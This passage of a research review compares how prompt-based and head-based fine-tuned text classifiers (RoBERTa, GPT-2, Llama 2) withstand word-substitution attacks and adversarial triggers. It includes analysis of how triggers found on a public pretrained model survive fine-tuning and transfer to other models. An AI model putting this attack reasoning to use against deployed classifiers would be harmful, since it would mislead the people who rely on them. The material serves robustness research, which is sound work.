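They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts on 14 tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class. By their count, the kernel classifier came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on 8 of them. The count of 12 is slightly generous, because the threshold was 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy, and with plain gradient descent the average results on three tasks (TREC, MNLI and SNLI) fall below it.

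To test linearization, they replaced the fine-tuned model with its linear approximation and measured how much of the improvement remained. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the tasks with 64 examples per class. MR is another set of film reviews, SST-5 involves sorting reviews into five grades, and SNLI is a task like MNLI.

| Task | Pretrained, with prompt | Linear approximation | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement kept |
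|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93 |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93 |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65 |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40 |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35 |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26 |

The linear approximation works very well for two-class film reviews but poorly for tasks that compare sentences. Malladi and colleagues counted linearization as present if the linearized model kept at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Their threshold for fixed features was even looser, allowing kernel entries to change by up to twice their original size on average. They chose both thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

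Five tasks consistently lacked kernel behaviour: TREC (sorting questions by type), MPQA (judging the polarity of short phrases), MNLI, SNLI and QNLI. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused this. The TREC template adds only a blank and a colon, and the label word "Maybe" makes ungrammatical sentences in MNLI and SNLI. But the pretrained model does much better than guessing on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel classifier fails, and hardly better than guessing on QNLI and RTE, where the kernel classifier often succeeds. One would expect the reverse from the theory, and they don't explain the discrepancy. AG News also lacked kernel behaviour with the Adam optimizer, but they attribute that to the larger learning rate that gave the best accuracy, not to the prompt.

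The comparison with heads measures how far the kernel classifier falls short of fine-tuning. A large shortfall suggests that fine-tuning does something a small linear change cannot. Accuracies are in percent, with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Prompt: fine-tuned | Prompt: kernel | Head: fine-tuned | Head: kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
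| Customer reviews | 94.3 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 82.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 54.4 |
| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| TREC | 93.2 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.9 |

The kernel classifier falls short of fine-tuning by much more with a classifier head than with a prompt on both review tasks, and by twice as much on QNLI. The shortfall is the same on AG News, and on TREC the kernel does worse with the prompt. The shortfall also depends on the template: with 16 examples per class on SST-2, it was 0.7 points with a hand-written template and 9.8 points with a null template.

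Malladi and colleagues started the heads in this comparison from a linear probe, which gave them an advantage over ordinary heads, which start from random values. Ordinary heads might therefore show an even larger shortfall. The result also suggests that a good starting head is not enough to produce kernel behaviour, even though it prevents most of the feature distortion in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The two theories therefore describe slightly different things.

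The kernel shortfall is indirect evidence about how far the pretrained model moves. Malladi and colleagues measured linearization and fixed features on prompt-based classifiers, while Tomihari and Sato studied classifiers with heads. In these experiments, neither group compared how far the backbone moves with a prompt and with a head on the same task. The usual explanation of the trigger results depends on this comparison.

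### Training with and without a prompt

An experiment with a very weak training method gives a different kind of evidence that prompts make fine-tuning easier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced MeZO, which trains a model without backpropagation. At each step, MeZO measures the loss after shifting all the weights slightly in a random direction, and again after shifting them equally far the opposite way. It then moves the weights along that direction towards the lower loss. This saves a lot of memory, but each step gives little information about how to improve the weights.

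They trained RoBERTa-large this way on 16 examples per class, using at most 10,000 runs of the model. Accuracies are in percent, and the pretrained column gives the prompt-based classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Task | Pretrained, with prompt | MeZO with prompt | MeZO without prompt | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 50.0 |
| SNLI | 50.2 | 65.1 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
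| TREC | 32.0 | 66.7 | 19.5 | 16.7 |

Without a prompt, MeZO learned almost nothing. The prompt's higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the difference, because accuracy with a prompt also rose by 11 to 35 points during training. Gao and colleagues reached 81.4% on SST-2 by training a head with ordinary fine-tuning on similarly few examples. The task is therefore learnable without a prompt, but much harder for a method that takes such uninformative steps.

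This fits the idea that a prompt-based classifier needs only a simple adjustment. However, MeZO also worked on SNLI and TREC, where the earlier experiments had not found kernel behaviour, so its success is not evidence of that behaviour. The experiment also did not measure how far the weights moved.

### Why a trigger could survive fine-tuning

The linear formula suggests how a prompt-based classifier could inherit a trigger from its backbone. This is an inference, since Malladi and colleagues did not apply their theory to attacks. Let m(x) be the margin, the score of the correct label word minus the score of the wrong one. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. Under kernel behaviour,

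m_tuned(x) ≈ m_pre(x) + c(x)

where m_pre is the margin in the pretrained model and c is the learned correction. Inserting a trigger t changes the fine-tuned margin by

m_tuned(x, t) − m_tuned(x) ≈ [m_pre(x, t) − m_pre(x)] + [c(x, t) − c(x)]

The first bracket is the trigger's effect on the public model, which an attacker can measure. If the trigger doesn't change the correction, the second bracket is zero and the trigger lowers the fine-tuned margin by as much as the pretrained one.

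In an example with invented numbers, the pretrained model again reads "No reason to watch it" and scores "terrible" 1.0 higher than "great". Fine-tuning on a few examples adds 1.5, for a margin of 2.5 and a probability of 92% for "negative". A trigger that lowers the pretrained margin by 3.0 brings the fine-tuned margin to −0.5, so the classifier predicts "positive". If training on many more examples adds 4.0 instead of 1.5, the margin is 5.0 without the trigger and 2.0 with it, and the prediction stays "negative". This matches Xu and colleagues' finding that AToP succeeds less often when the classifier has more training examples.

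The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The linear approximation has to hold for texts that contain a trigger. Malladi and colleagues tested it only on ordinary inputs.
- The trigger has to change the margin between the two label words, which AToP's search does not directly aim for.
- The correction has to stay about the same. It depends on how similar the text is to the training examples, and a string of web-page debris could reduce that similarity. If the correction in the first case fell from 1.5 to 0.5, the margin would drop to −1.5 and the trigger would work even better. A change in the opposite direction would protect the classifier.
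- More data has to enlarge the correction in the right direction. Contributions from different examples can also cancel out.

Long training also makes the linear formula less reliable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and this limit grows with training time. The paper assumes a squared loss and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, and it tests the theory with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The penalty keeps fine-tuning closer to linear, so by the argument above it might also help triggers survive, though the paper does not test any attacks.

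Null templates are a problem for this explanation. The kernel classifier does worse with them on film reviews, which suggests that fine-tuning has to change the model more. Fewer triggers should then still work after fine-tuning, but Xu and colleagues found that AToP works much better against null templates than against hand-written ones. Perhaps triggers shift the pretrained margin more when no fixed words surround the blank, and this outweighs the larger change from fine-tuning. Measuring the margins before and after fine-tuning would test this.

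Triggers may also fail against heads because an attacker without the head's weights would not know which way to push the [CLS] vector. This would be true even if fine-tuning did not move the backbone at all, so AToP's success against prompts and AToFT's failure against heads are weak evidence that heads move the backbone further.

### Evidence from attacked vision models

Neither theory covers inputs chosen by an attacker. Kumar and colleagues' theorem concerns average error on unfamiliar data, and the kernel theorem concerns the course of training. Staying close to the pretrained model could help against word substitution if the original features work better for rare synonyms, as in the example of rare praise, but it could also preserve the backbone's original weaknesses. Raman and colleagues tested part of this idea by attacking text classifiers whose heads started from a linear probe.

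Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing on adversarial data with ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool an image classifier. Linear probing scored 45.7% on it and full fine-tuning 27.8%. As with AdvGLUE, nobody searched for inputs that fool the specific classifiers being tested.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned a vision Transformer with seven methods and attacked it repeatedly during training with tiny changes to the pixels. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 with several methods, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The later decline in accuracy under attack is consistent with the theory that moving further from the pretrained model destroys robust features.

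Their results for linear probing don't fit that account. Linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged, but it gave the worst balance of accuracy and robustness on three of the five datasets and a below-average balance on the other two. Full fine-tuning was also below average on most of the datasets. The best results came from methods that change a small number of weights inside the backbone. Moving the pretrained model to some extent therefore seems to help, at least on images.

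Li and colleagues also disagree with Kumar and colleagues about unfamiliar data. Both groups tested on DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and photographs of the same kinds of object. Li and colleagues got 73% with full fine-tuning and 61% with linear probing, while Kumar and colleagues got 55.5% with full fine-tuning and 79.7% with linear probing. The two groups used different backbones and different versions of the dataset, and Li and colleagues report the best score reached during training. Feature distortion evidently does not always outweigh the benefits of full fine-tuning.

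These experiments provide little evidence about text classifiers, because Li and colleagues used a single backbone and attacked pixels, not tokens. They also tested nothing resembling a prompt, so their results help show how far fine-tuning should move a model, but not whether a prompt reduces that movement.

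## Ablations that isolate the head, the template and the label words

Raman and colleagues also tried to find out why prompt-based classifiers resist word substitution better than classifiers with a head. They changed one part of a RoBERTa-base classifier at a time, trained each version on the full BoolQ and AG News datasets, and attacked it with TextFooler and the word-swap version of TextBugger.

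They attribute the robustness advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning to two causes. The first is that a classifier head adds random parameters, which damage the backbone during fine-tuning. The second, which they call task alignment, is that filling a blank matches what the backbone learned in pretraining. Their results support the first cause fairly well but the second much less, because a prompt with a single template is only about as robust as a head with fewer weights or better starting weights. Most of the remaining advantage comes from averaging over four templates.

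### Changes to the head

Raman and colleagues built four variants of the classifier head:

- ProjectCLS leaves out the random 768 × 768 dense layer in RoBERTa's standard head, so the [CLS] vector goes straight into a small random matrix with one row per class.
- CLSPrompt has no random parameters. It feeds the [CLS] vector into the backbone's pretrained masked-word output and compares the scores of the label words there.
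- LPFT ("linear probe, then fine-tune") is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues proposed for feature distortion. The starting head is a logistic regression fitted to the [CLS] vectors, with no dense layer.
- DenseLPFT is the same as LPFT, but with a random dense layer between the [CLS] vector and the fitted head.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column is the average gain over the standard head, calculated from the other four.

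| Classifier | BoolQ: TextFooler | BoolQ: TextBugger | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 | – |
| ProjectCLS | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 | 5.9 |
| CLSPrompt | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 6.3 |
| LPFT | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 6.6 |
| DenseLPFT | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt, one template | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 6.3 |
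| Prompt, four templates | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 | 10.4 |

Clean accuracy varied little, from 80.6% to 82.4% on BoolQ and from 93.7% to 94.7% on AG News.

ProjectCLS removes a whole layer, and a shallower head might be more robust for another reason, so ProjectCLS alone cannot show that random weights are the problem. CLSPrompt is a better test because it passes the [CLS] vector through a dense layer, as the standard head does, but its layers start from pretrained weights. In Hugging Face's code, CLSPrompt also has a different activation function from the standard head and an extra normalization step. Under TextFooler, CLSPrompt was 8.3 points more robust than the standard head on BoolQ and 4.3 points more robust on AG News.

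The LPFT ablation tests whether a better starting head helps against attacks. Theory had left this open, since Kumar and colleagues proved that a well-initialized head prevents distortion, but only for perfect pretrained features. LPFT gained about as much as CLSPrompt. Adding the random dense layer made LPFT 2.3 to 3.8 points worse, which is further evidence against random weights.

Surprisingly, DenseLPFT still beat the standard head in all four comparisons. Its final matrix was fitted to the [CLS] vector but receives the output of a random layer, so at the start of fine-tuning its predictions should be no better than those of a random head. The size of the fitted weights may explain the gain. Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing on RoBERTa-base increased the norm of the head's weights from 0.8 to 31 on RTE. When they rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger weights almost always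 led to smaller changes in the backbone's features. DenseLPFT's fitted matrix would keep its large norm even though its directions were no longer meaningful. Tomihari and Sato did not attack their classifiers, so this explanation is untested.

Raman and colleagues overstate some of these gains in their text. They write that ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt are on average about 8% more robust than the standard head, which is correct for BoolQ, but the gains on AG News are only 3.4 to 4.9 points. They also write that DenseLPFT is over 10% more robust, but their table shows a gain of at most 5.7 points. The 10% claim holds as a relative increase on BoolQ (20% under TextFooler and 11% under TextBugger), but not on AG News.

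Batch size could also account for some of the gains. The paper doesn't specify one for the modified heads. If they were trained with the smaller batches used for prompt-based fine-tuning, they received more weight updates than the standard heads.

### One template compared with a better head

The four-template prompt beats every head in the table, but a fairer comparison uses a single template. Raman and colleagues trained a separate BoolQ classifier with each of their four templates, and a fifth with random words:

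| Template | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer to the question is [MASK]" | 81.5 | 38.5 |
| "The answer is [MASK]" | 82.0 | 38.1 |
| "Ruby emerald [MASK]" | 81.4 | 36.8 |
| Null template | 81.7 | 36.1 |
| "I think [MASK]" | 81.9 | 35.9 |

The four regular templates average about 37%, almost the same as ProjectCLS (37.4%) and LPFT (37.5%). A developer who fine-tunes RoBERTa on BoolQ could therefore get the benefit of a single template by deleting one layer from the head. Under TextBugger, the one-template prompt in the first table is slightly worse than ProjectCLS, CLSPrompt and LPFT. That prompt seems to be "I think [MASK]", the weakest of the four templates, since the two have identical scores.

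On AG News, the prompt has a small advantage. Under TextFooler, one template scored 48.6%, compared with 47.2% for CLSPrompt and 46.5% for LPFT. Under TextBugger, the same template led LPFT by only 0.1 points. Scores varied by about one or two points between training runs, so the lead over CLSPrompt could easily be due to chance. The 2.1-point lead over LPFT under TextFooler is more likely to be real.

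The comparison with CLSPrompt tests whether task alignment affects robustness. Both classifiers use the pretrained masked-word output and have no randomly initialized parameters, but only the prompt takes its answer from a blank, as in pretraining. Averaged over the four comparisons, both have a robust accuracy of 49.1%, which suggests that this match with pretraining matters little. With thousands of training examples, the backbone evidently learns to put the answer at [CLS] just as robustly as at a blank.

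Template wording also matters little here. The two templates that mention an answer did about two points better than the others, and random words did as well as the null template. Templates made a much bigger difference in Xu and colleagues' trigger experiments, where the classifiers had far fewer training examples.

Prompts may have a more lasting advantage on unfamiliar data. Raman and colleagues also tested LPFT in the experiment with five sentiment datasets. When the training and test data came from different datasets, LPFT averaged 87.4% accuracy, closing less than a third of the gap between the standard head (86.7%) and prompts (89.2%). However, this test involved no attacker and used small training sets, so the result may reflect how quickly models learn a task with prompts.

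### What averaging over templates adds

Using four templates instead of one raises robust accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler from about 37% to 42.9%. About 6 points of the prompt's lead over the standard head therefore come from averaging, and about 9 come from the first template.

MVP averages scores, not final answers. With T templates, the score of class k is

s_k(x) = (1/T) Σ_j w_k · h_MASK(x, template j)

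where w_k is the output column of the label word for class k, and h_MASK(x, template j) is the vector at the blank in template j. The attacker has to make the average score of a wrong class higher than that of the correct one. Suppose that the correct label word leads by 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in the four templates, for an average of 1.5. A word swap lowers the first lead by 1.5 and the others by 0.5 each. The first template alone would now give the wrong answer, since its lead is −1.0, but the average lead is still 0.75. Averaging therefore protects against swaps that exploit the weakness of one template, but not against those that hurt all four equally.

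The steady improvement that Raman and colleagues describe as the number of templates grows appears on BoolQ but not on AG News. With one to four templates, robust accuracy under TextFooler was 35.9%, 37.4%, 40.8% and 42.9% on BoolQ, and 48.6%, 50.8%, 48.4% and 51.4% on AG News, where the three-template result varied by 3.4 points between runs. Averaging over templates probably helps on AG News too, but by less.

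The number of templates changed in both training and prediction. Training on each example in four wordings might make the backbone more robust even without averaging at prediction time. Training with four templates and predicting with one would separate the two effects.

The experiments also lack a classifier-head model that averages several predictions. One could train a head on the same text with different fixed phrases added, then average its scores. If this model gained as much as MVP does, averaging would be a useful defence but not a reason to prefer prompts. PET's good results on AdvGLUE could also come from combining several templates rather than from prompting itself.

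Using several label words per class also improves robustness. For BoolQ, the extended version accepts "false", "wrong", "incorrect" or "invalid" for one class and "true", "correct", "valid" or "accurate" for the other, and takes the highest-scoring word of each group at each blank. With four templates, this raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 42.9% to 46.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 54.0% on AG News, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. With a single template on BoolQ, the gain was 1.5 points. Extra label words add almost no computation because they require no extra backbone runs, whereas each extra template adds one.

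The four-template figure for BoolQ under TextBugger is uncertain. Raman and colleagues report 49.8% in the template experiment but 46.8% in their main results, for what should be the same classifier. If the lower figure is right, four templates beat LPFT by only 0.4 points there.

### A backbone without pretraining

To test task alignment, Raman and colleagues repeated the comparison using a single template and an untrained RoBERTa, whose weights all start from random values. All figures are percentages.

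| Classifier | BoolQ: clean | BoolQ: TextFooler | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, untrained backbone | 67.0 | 14.8 | 89.5 | 13.4 |
| Prompt, untrained backbone | 67.5 | 11.7 | 90.1 | 12.2 |
| Head, pretrained backbone | 80.6 | 28.2 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| Prompt, pretrained backbone | 81.9 | 35.9 | 94.6 | 48.6 |

Without pretraining, the prompt has no advantage and may be slightly worse, though the differences are within the variation between runs. Raman and colleagues conclude that alignment with the pretraining task is crucial for robustness.

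The experiment shows that the prompt's advantage depends on pretraining, and that pretraining makes both methods far more robust. On AG News, the classifiers without pretraining are nearly as accurate as the pretrained ones on clean inputs but lose about 85% of their correct answers under TextFooler.

But the experiment with an untrained model does not show that the fill-in-the-blank format is responsible for the advantage. An untrained model's masked-word output is as random as a new head, so a prompt no longer avoids random parameters. The random-parameter explanation therefore also predicts that the advantage will disappear, and the experiment cannot favor either explanation. Raman and colleagues note that the random-parameter explanation applies only to pretrained models.

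A better test would keep the pretraining and change only the format. CLSPrompt comes close to this and found no overall difference. Another test could use a backbone pretrained without masked words, so that its output layer is trained but its pretraining does not resemble a prompt.

### BERT's smaller head

If RoBERTa's randomly initialized dense layer caused most of the weakness, classifier heads should do much better relative to prompts on BERT than on RoBERTa. BERT's dense layer is pretrained, so a BERT head adds only as many randomly initialized weights as ProjectCLS.

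Yet the BERT-base head still trails the four-template prompt by an average of 8.2 points on BoolQ and AG News under TextFooler and TextBugger. On RoBERTa, the prompt leads ProjectCLS by 4.5 points and the standard head by 10.4. BERT's gap is therefore closer to the gap for RoBERTa's standard head than to the gap for ProjectCLS.

Raman and colleagues report no single-template results for BERT, so it is unclear how much of its gap comes from averaging. On RoBERTa, using four templates instead of one added about 4 points on average in these four comparisons. If the same is true of BERT, another 4 points remain to be explained. The fill-in-the-blank format might matter more for BERT, or a layer trained in BERT to judge the order of passages may be a poor starting point for other tasks. BERT's results with the head also varied a lot between runs on BoolQ under TextFooler, with a spread of 4.4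 points. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the random dense layer is the only reason heads are less robust.

### Label words without meaning

Raman and colleagues also replaced the label words with unrelated names: "jack" and "john" for the two answers in BoolQ, and "jack", "john", "ann" and "ruby" for the four topics in AG News. They kept the four templates.

| | BoolQ: clean | BoolQ: TextFooler | BoolQ: TextBugger | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger |
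|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 82.0 | 42.9 | 49.8 | 94.3 | 51.4 | 68.7 |
| Random names | 80.9 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 93.4 | 50.3 | 68.3 |

The random names kept 85% to 95% of the prompt's advantage over the standard head. (The paper's text puts the loss within 1%, but it is 1.7 points on BoolQ under TextBugger and 1.1 on AG News under TextFooler.)

This result is evidence against one version of the idea that prompts are robust because they stay close to the pretrained model. Pretraining would not lead even the best backbone to fill a blank with "john" when the answer to a question is yes. A task with random names as label words is therefore not natural in the sense of Malladi and colleagues, for the same reason that a task with a random head is not.

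The formula for the margin leads to the same conclusion. With "jack" and "john", the pretrained margin is just noise for the task, so the learned correction has to supply all the separation between the classes. If robustness against word substitution came from a good pretrained margin, most of it should have disappeared.

BoolQ alone would be weak evidence for this, because the backbone may not answer the questions well enough before fine-tuning for "true" and "false" to be useful labels. AG News is probably a stronger test. A backbone pretrained on a lot of news is likely to assign "sports" a higher probability than "politics" after a report on a football match. Random label words remove that advantage, but using them lowered robust accuracy by only about one point or less.

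The argument concerns the backbone's predictions, so its features may still matter. A classifier can learn an arbitrary meaning for "jack" and still keep the vectors that let the backbone treat near-synonyms alike, so the random names do not rule out feature distortion as the reason heads are weaker. They also do not strictly rule out kernel behaviour, which may also occur when a task is not natural.

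Random names also raise a problem for the explanation based on random parameters, because the model must learn new meanings for existing output weights. Raman and colleagues answer that this affects only 768 numbers per label word, far fewer than in a dense layer. They also tried label words from unused slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary, whose weights have no learned meaning. With these words, robust accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 41.2%, compared with 42.1% for random names and 42.9% for the class names. A small set of untrained output weights therefore seems to do little harm if the layers before it are pretrained.

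All three prompt versions beat ProjectCLS (37.4%), which has about as many new weights. Raman and colleagues attribute this difference to task alignment, but averaging is enough to explain it. The prompt versions average over four templates, and ProjectCLS does not. With one template, even the version that uses class names as label words scores about 37%.

### Random names with less training data

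The backbone's knowledge of the label words could matter more when there are few examples to learn new meanings from. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, ran a similar test with RoBERTa-large, but measured only ordinary performance, not adversarial robustness. They trained models with prompts and with heads on between 10 examples and the full dataset, and plotted performance against the number of examples. They averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves to estimate how many extra examples a head needs to match a prompt, and repeated the estimate with random first names as label words.

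| Task | Prompt's advantage, normal label words | Prompt's advantage, random names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 examples | 3,355 examples |
| BoolQ | 752 | 453 |
| RTE | 282 | −122 |
| CB | 90 | 12 |

(CB is a small dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, with only 250 training examples.)

On MNLI, which has almost 400,000 examples, random names barely reduced the prompt's advantage over a head. On BoolQ, the prompt kept 60% of its advantage. On the two smallest tasks, most or all of the advantage disappeared, and on RTE a prompt with random names did worse than a head. Le Scao and Rush conclude that a model can learn what the names stand for if it has enough data, and that it still benefits from the template.

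So Raman and colleagues' result probably holds only for large training sets. AToP's targets were trained on 16 to 64 examples per class, about as few as in the small tasks here. A classifier trained on so little data has to rely more on what the backbone already predicts, which may well affect how easily a trigger can fool it. Nobody seems to have tested random label words against triggers, although the experiment would be simple. If AToP works by disturbing the backbone's existing preference between label words, changing "good" and "bad" to "jack" and "john" should change its success rate.

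### Later work on how the head starts

No later study found so far has repeated these head experiments with attacks on text. The closest work is on images. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared random heads with heads first trained on adversarially altered images while the backbone was frozen. They then fine-tuned the models on altered images. Across five datasets, the trained heads raised average accuracy by 2.4 points under attack and 3.9 points on clean images.

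They started from a backbone whose pretraining had already included adversarial attacks. With an ordinary backbone, training only the head gave less than 5% accuracy under attack, even when the training images were adversarially altered. With the robust backbone and ordinary training on Caltech256, head-only training gave at least 20 points more accuracy under attack than any method that changed the backbone. This suggests that protecting the pretrained features preserves robustness only if the backbone is already robust. RoBERTa had no adversarial pretraining, but its features may still be fairly robust to near-synonym swaps, because those words appeared in many similar contexts in its pretraining data.

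*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) measured how far a model's weights moved from their starting values during training on IMDB. The distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning, and it was larger when the training objective emphasized robustness more and clean accuracy less. The distance alone does not show whether the extra movement helped or was a harmful side effect, but it does mean that a small change in the weights is not a reliable sign of a robust classifier.

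The pretraining method may also matter. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, under six attacks. Robustness fell in all eight BERT-type pairs and rose in both ELECTRA pairs. This suggests that results from RoBERTa may not carry over to every encoder, although the comparison does not isolate the head.

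ModernBERT would be a good model on which to repeat the ablations. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, fine-tuned a large version of it through its masked-word output and found that this matched or beat classifier heads on a range of language-understanding tasks. Their result concerns ordinary performance, but it shows that prompt-based fine-tuning works on a current encoder. The repeated ablations would attack a single-template prompt, an average over several templates, and heads with and without random dense layers, to test whether the pattern found on RoBERTa still holds.

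## Evidence from generative language models

Generative language models such as GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next word of a text rather than a hidden word in the middle. Prompts also help GPT-2 withstand word substitution, but less than they help RoBERTa when clean accuracies are equal. Researchers have tried triggers on generative models that answer with a label word. The trigger results are still harder to check on generative models, because no study found so far has tested triggers from a pretrained model on generative classifiers both with and without a head.

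### Heads and label words on a next-word model

In a generative model, the vector for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A head at the start of the text, where BERT has [CLS], would therefore see nothing of the review. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, attach the head to the last token instead, because its vector can draw on the whole text:

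z(x) = W h_last(x) + b

Here h_last(x) is the last token's vector, W and b are the new weights, and z(x) contains one score per class.

With label words, the template has to come at the end, so that the answer is the next word. The model receives "No reason to watch it. It was", and the classifier compares "great" and "terrible" as continuations:

score("great") = w_great · h_last(x, template)

As before, w_great comes from the pretrained output matrix. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Developers often train such classifiers by ordinary next-word prediction, which raises the correct label's probability relative to the whole vocabulary, not just the other labels.

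In a generative model, prompt-based and classifier-head fine-tuning both classify from the last token position, where pretraining has already taught the model to make predictions. In RoBERTa, switching from a head to a prompt changes the position as well as the output weights. With a generative model, researchers could give both classifiers the same template and change only the output weights, but none of the experiments below does this.

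### Word substitution on GPT-2

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on BoolQ and AG News, once with a classifier head and once with MVP's four templates, all placed at the end of the input. This is the only attack experiment found that tests both a classifier head and label words on the same generative model. Accuracies are in percent.

| Classifier | BoolQ: clean | BoolQ: TextFooler | BoolQ: TextBugger | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger |
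|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 61.0 | 20.2 | 24.9 | 93.7 | 27.6 | 58.2 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 93.8 | 31.4 | 61.0 |
| Head, adversarial training | 60.5 | 22.0 | 31.8 | 92.4 | 39.6 | 61.3 |
| Prompt, adversarial training | 71.8 | 30.1 | 41.2 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 64.4 |

On BoolQ under TextFooler, the prompt-based classifier's accuracy is 8.5 points higher than the classifier head's (28.7% vs. 20.2%), but its clean accuracy is also much higher (72.5% vs. 61.0%). The prompt-based classifier kept 40% of its correct answers under attack, and the head kept 33%. If the head had matched the prompt-based classifier's clean accuracy and still kept 33%, its robust accuracy would have been 24.0%, so clean accuracy would account for 3.8 of the 8.5 points. If the prompt-based classifier had the head's clean accuracy instead, the estimate would be 4.6 points. By either calculation, clean accuracy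 explains about half of the gap.

The other half is doubtful too, because the head hardly learned the task. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a classifier that always answered "yes" would do about as well as this head. The result of attacking such a poor classifier is weak evidence of how robust a well-trained head would be.

AG News gives a fairer comparison because clean accuracies are almost equal. Prompt-based fine-tuning leads by 3.8 points under TextFooler and 2.8 under TextBugger, less than half its lead on RoBERTa (8.6 and 6.9). The design of the classifier head may be one reason for the smaller lead. The standard GPT-2 classifier in Hugging Face's library has a single new matrix and no randomly initialized dense layer. If Raman and colleagues used it, their GPT-2 head resembles ProjectCLS, which trailed the four-template prompt by a similar 4.7 and 3.5 points on RoBERTa.

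Adversarial training also changes the ranking on AG News. An adversarially trained GPT-2 classifier head reaches 39.6% under TextFooler, compared with 31.4% for a prompt without adversarial training. On RoBERTa, prompts without adversarial training beat every adversarially trained head. A developer using GPT-2 for this task would therefore gain more from adversarial training than from switching to prompts, although combining the two works best.

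### Heads and label words on newer models

The direct comparisons found for current open-weight models measure ordinary performance rather than adversarial robustness. Yousefiramandi and Cooney classified patents with several such models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. They trained both classifier heads and label-word classifiers with LoRA, which leaves the backbone frozen. In their main comparison of five models, the best head had an F1 score of 0.860 on a five-class task, and the best label-word classifier had 0.853. On a second task, where a patent can belong to several classes, label words scored higher, at 0.819 compared with 0.797. Statistical tests on selected pairs of models found no significant difference on either task.

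However, heads were less reliable to train. Four runs with heads on Llama 3.2 3B failed to converge. On the instruction-tuned 1B version, heads scored about 0.60 on the five-class task, compared with 0.80 for label words. The poor performance of GPT-2's head on BoolQ may be another example of this problem.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked classifier heads on much larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters in the Pythia family and 14 billion in Qwen2.5. Their strongest attacker had full access to the finished classifier and added a short string to each text. Larger models were not consistently more robust. On IMDB, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124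 million.

Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5 models that answer in words, testing whether they would refuse harmful requests. Larger models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. They did not test label-word classifiers on the six classification tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a classifier head helped or hurt robustness.

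Reward models, which assess the quality of a language model's answers, allow a similar comparison without an attacker. Some use a head that outputs a score, while others generate their assessment as text. *GRAM* (2025) reports that models with a score head did better on test data similar to the training data, while those that generate text did better on unfamiliar data. This partly matches Raman and colleagues' finding on five sentiment datasets that prompts helped mainly when the test data came from a different dataset than the training data.

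### RoBERTa's triggers on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and Wang tested LinkPrompt triggers that they had found on RoBERTa-large against a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned with LoRA to answer with label words on the same six tasks. The triggers succeeded much more often than random strings. The difference between null and hand-written templates was much smaller than on BERT and RoBERTa, perhaps because every input also contained an instruction listing the label words, so even null templates came with some fixed text.

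Because the triggers came from a different model, this experiment suggests that some phrases disturb many language models, but it does not test whether a classifier inherits weaknesses from its own backbone. The effect may not depend on the trigger search, since LinkPrompt triggers read like headlines and menu items, and random strings do not. Ordinary menu text from a web page would be a better control.

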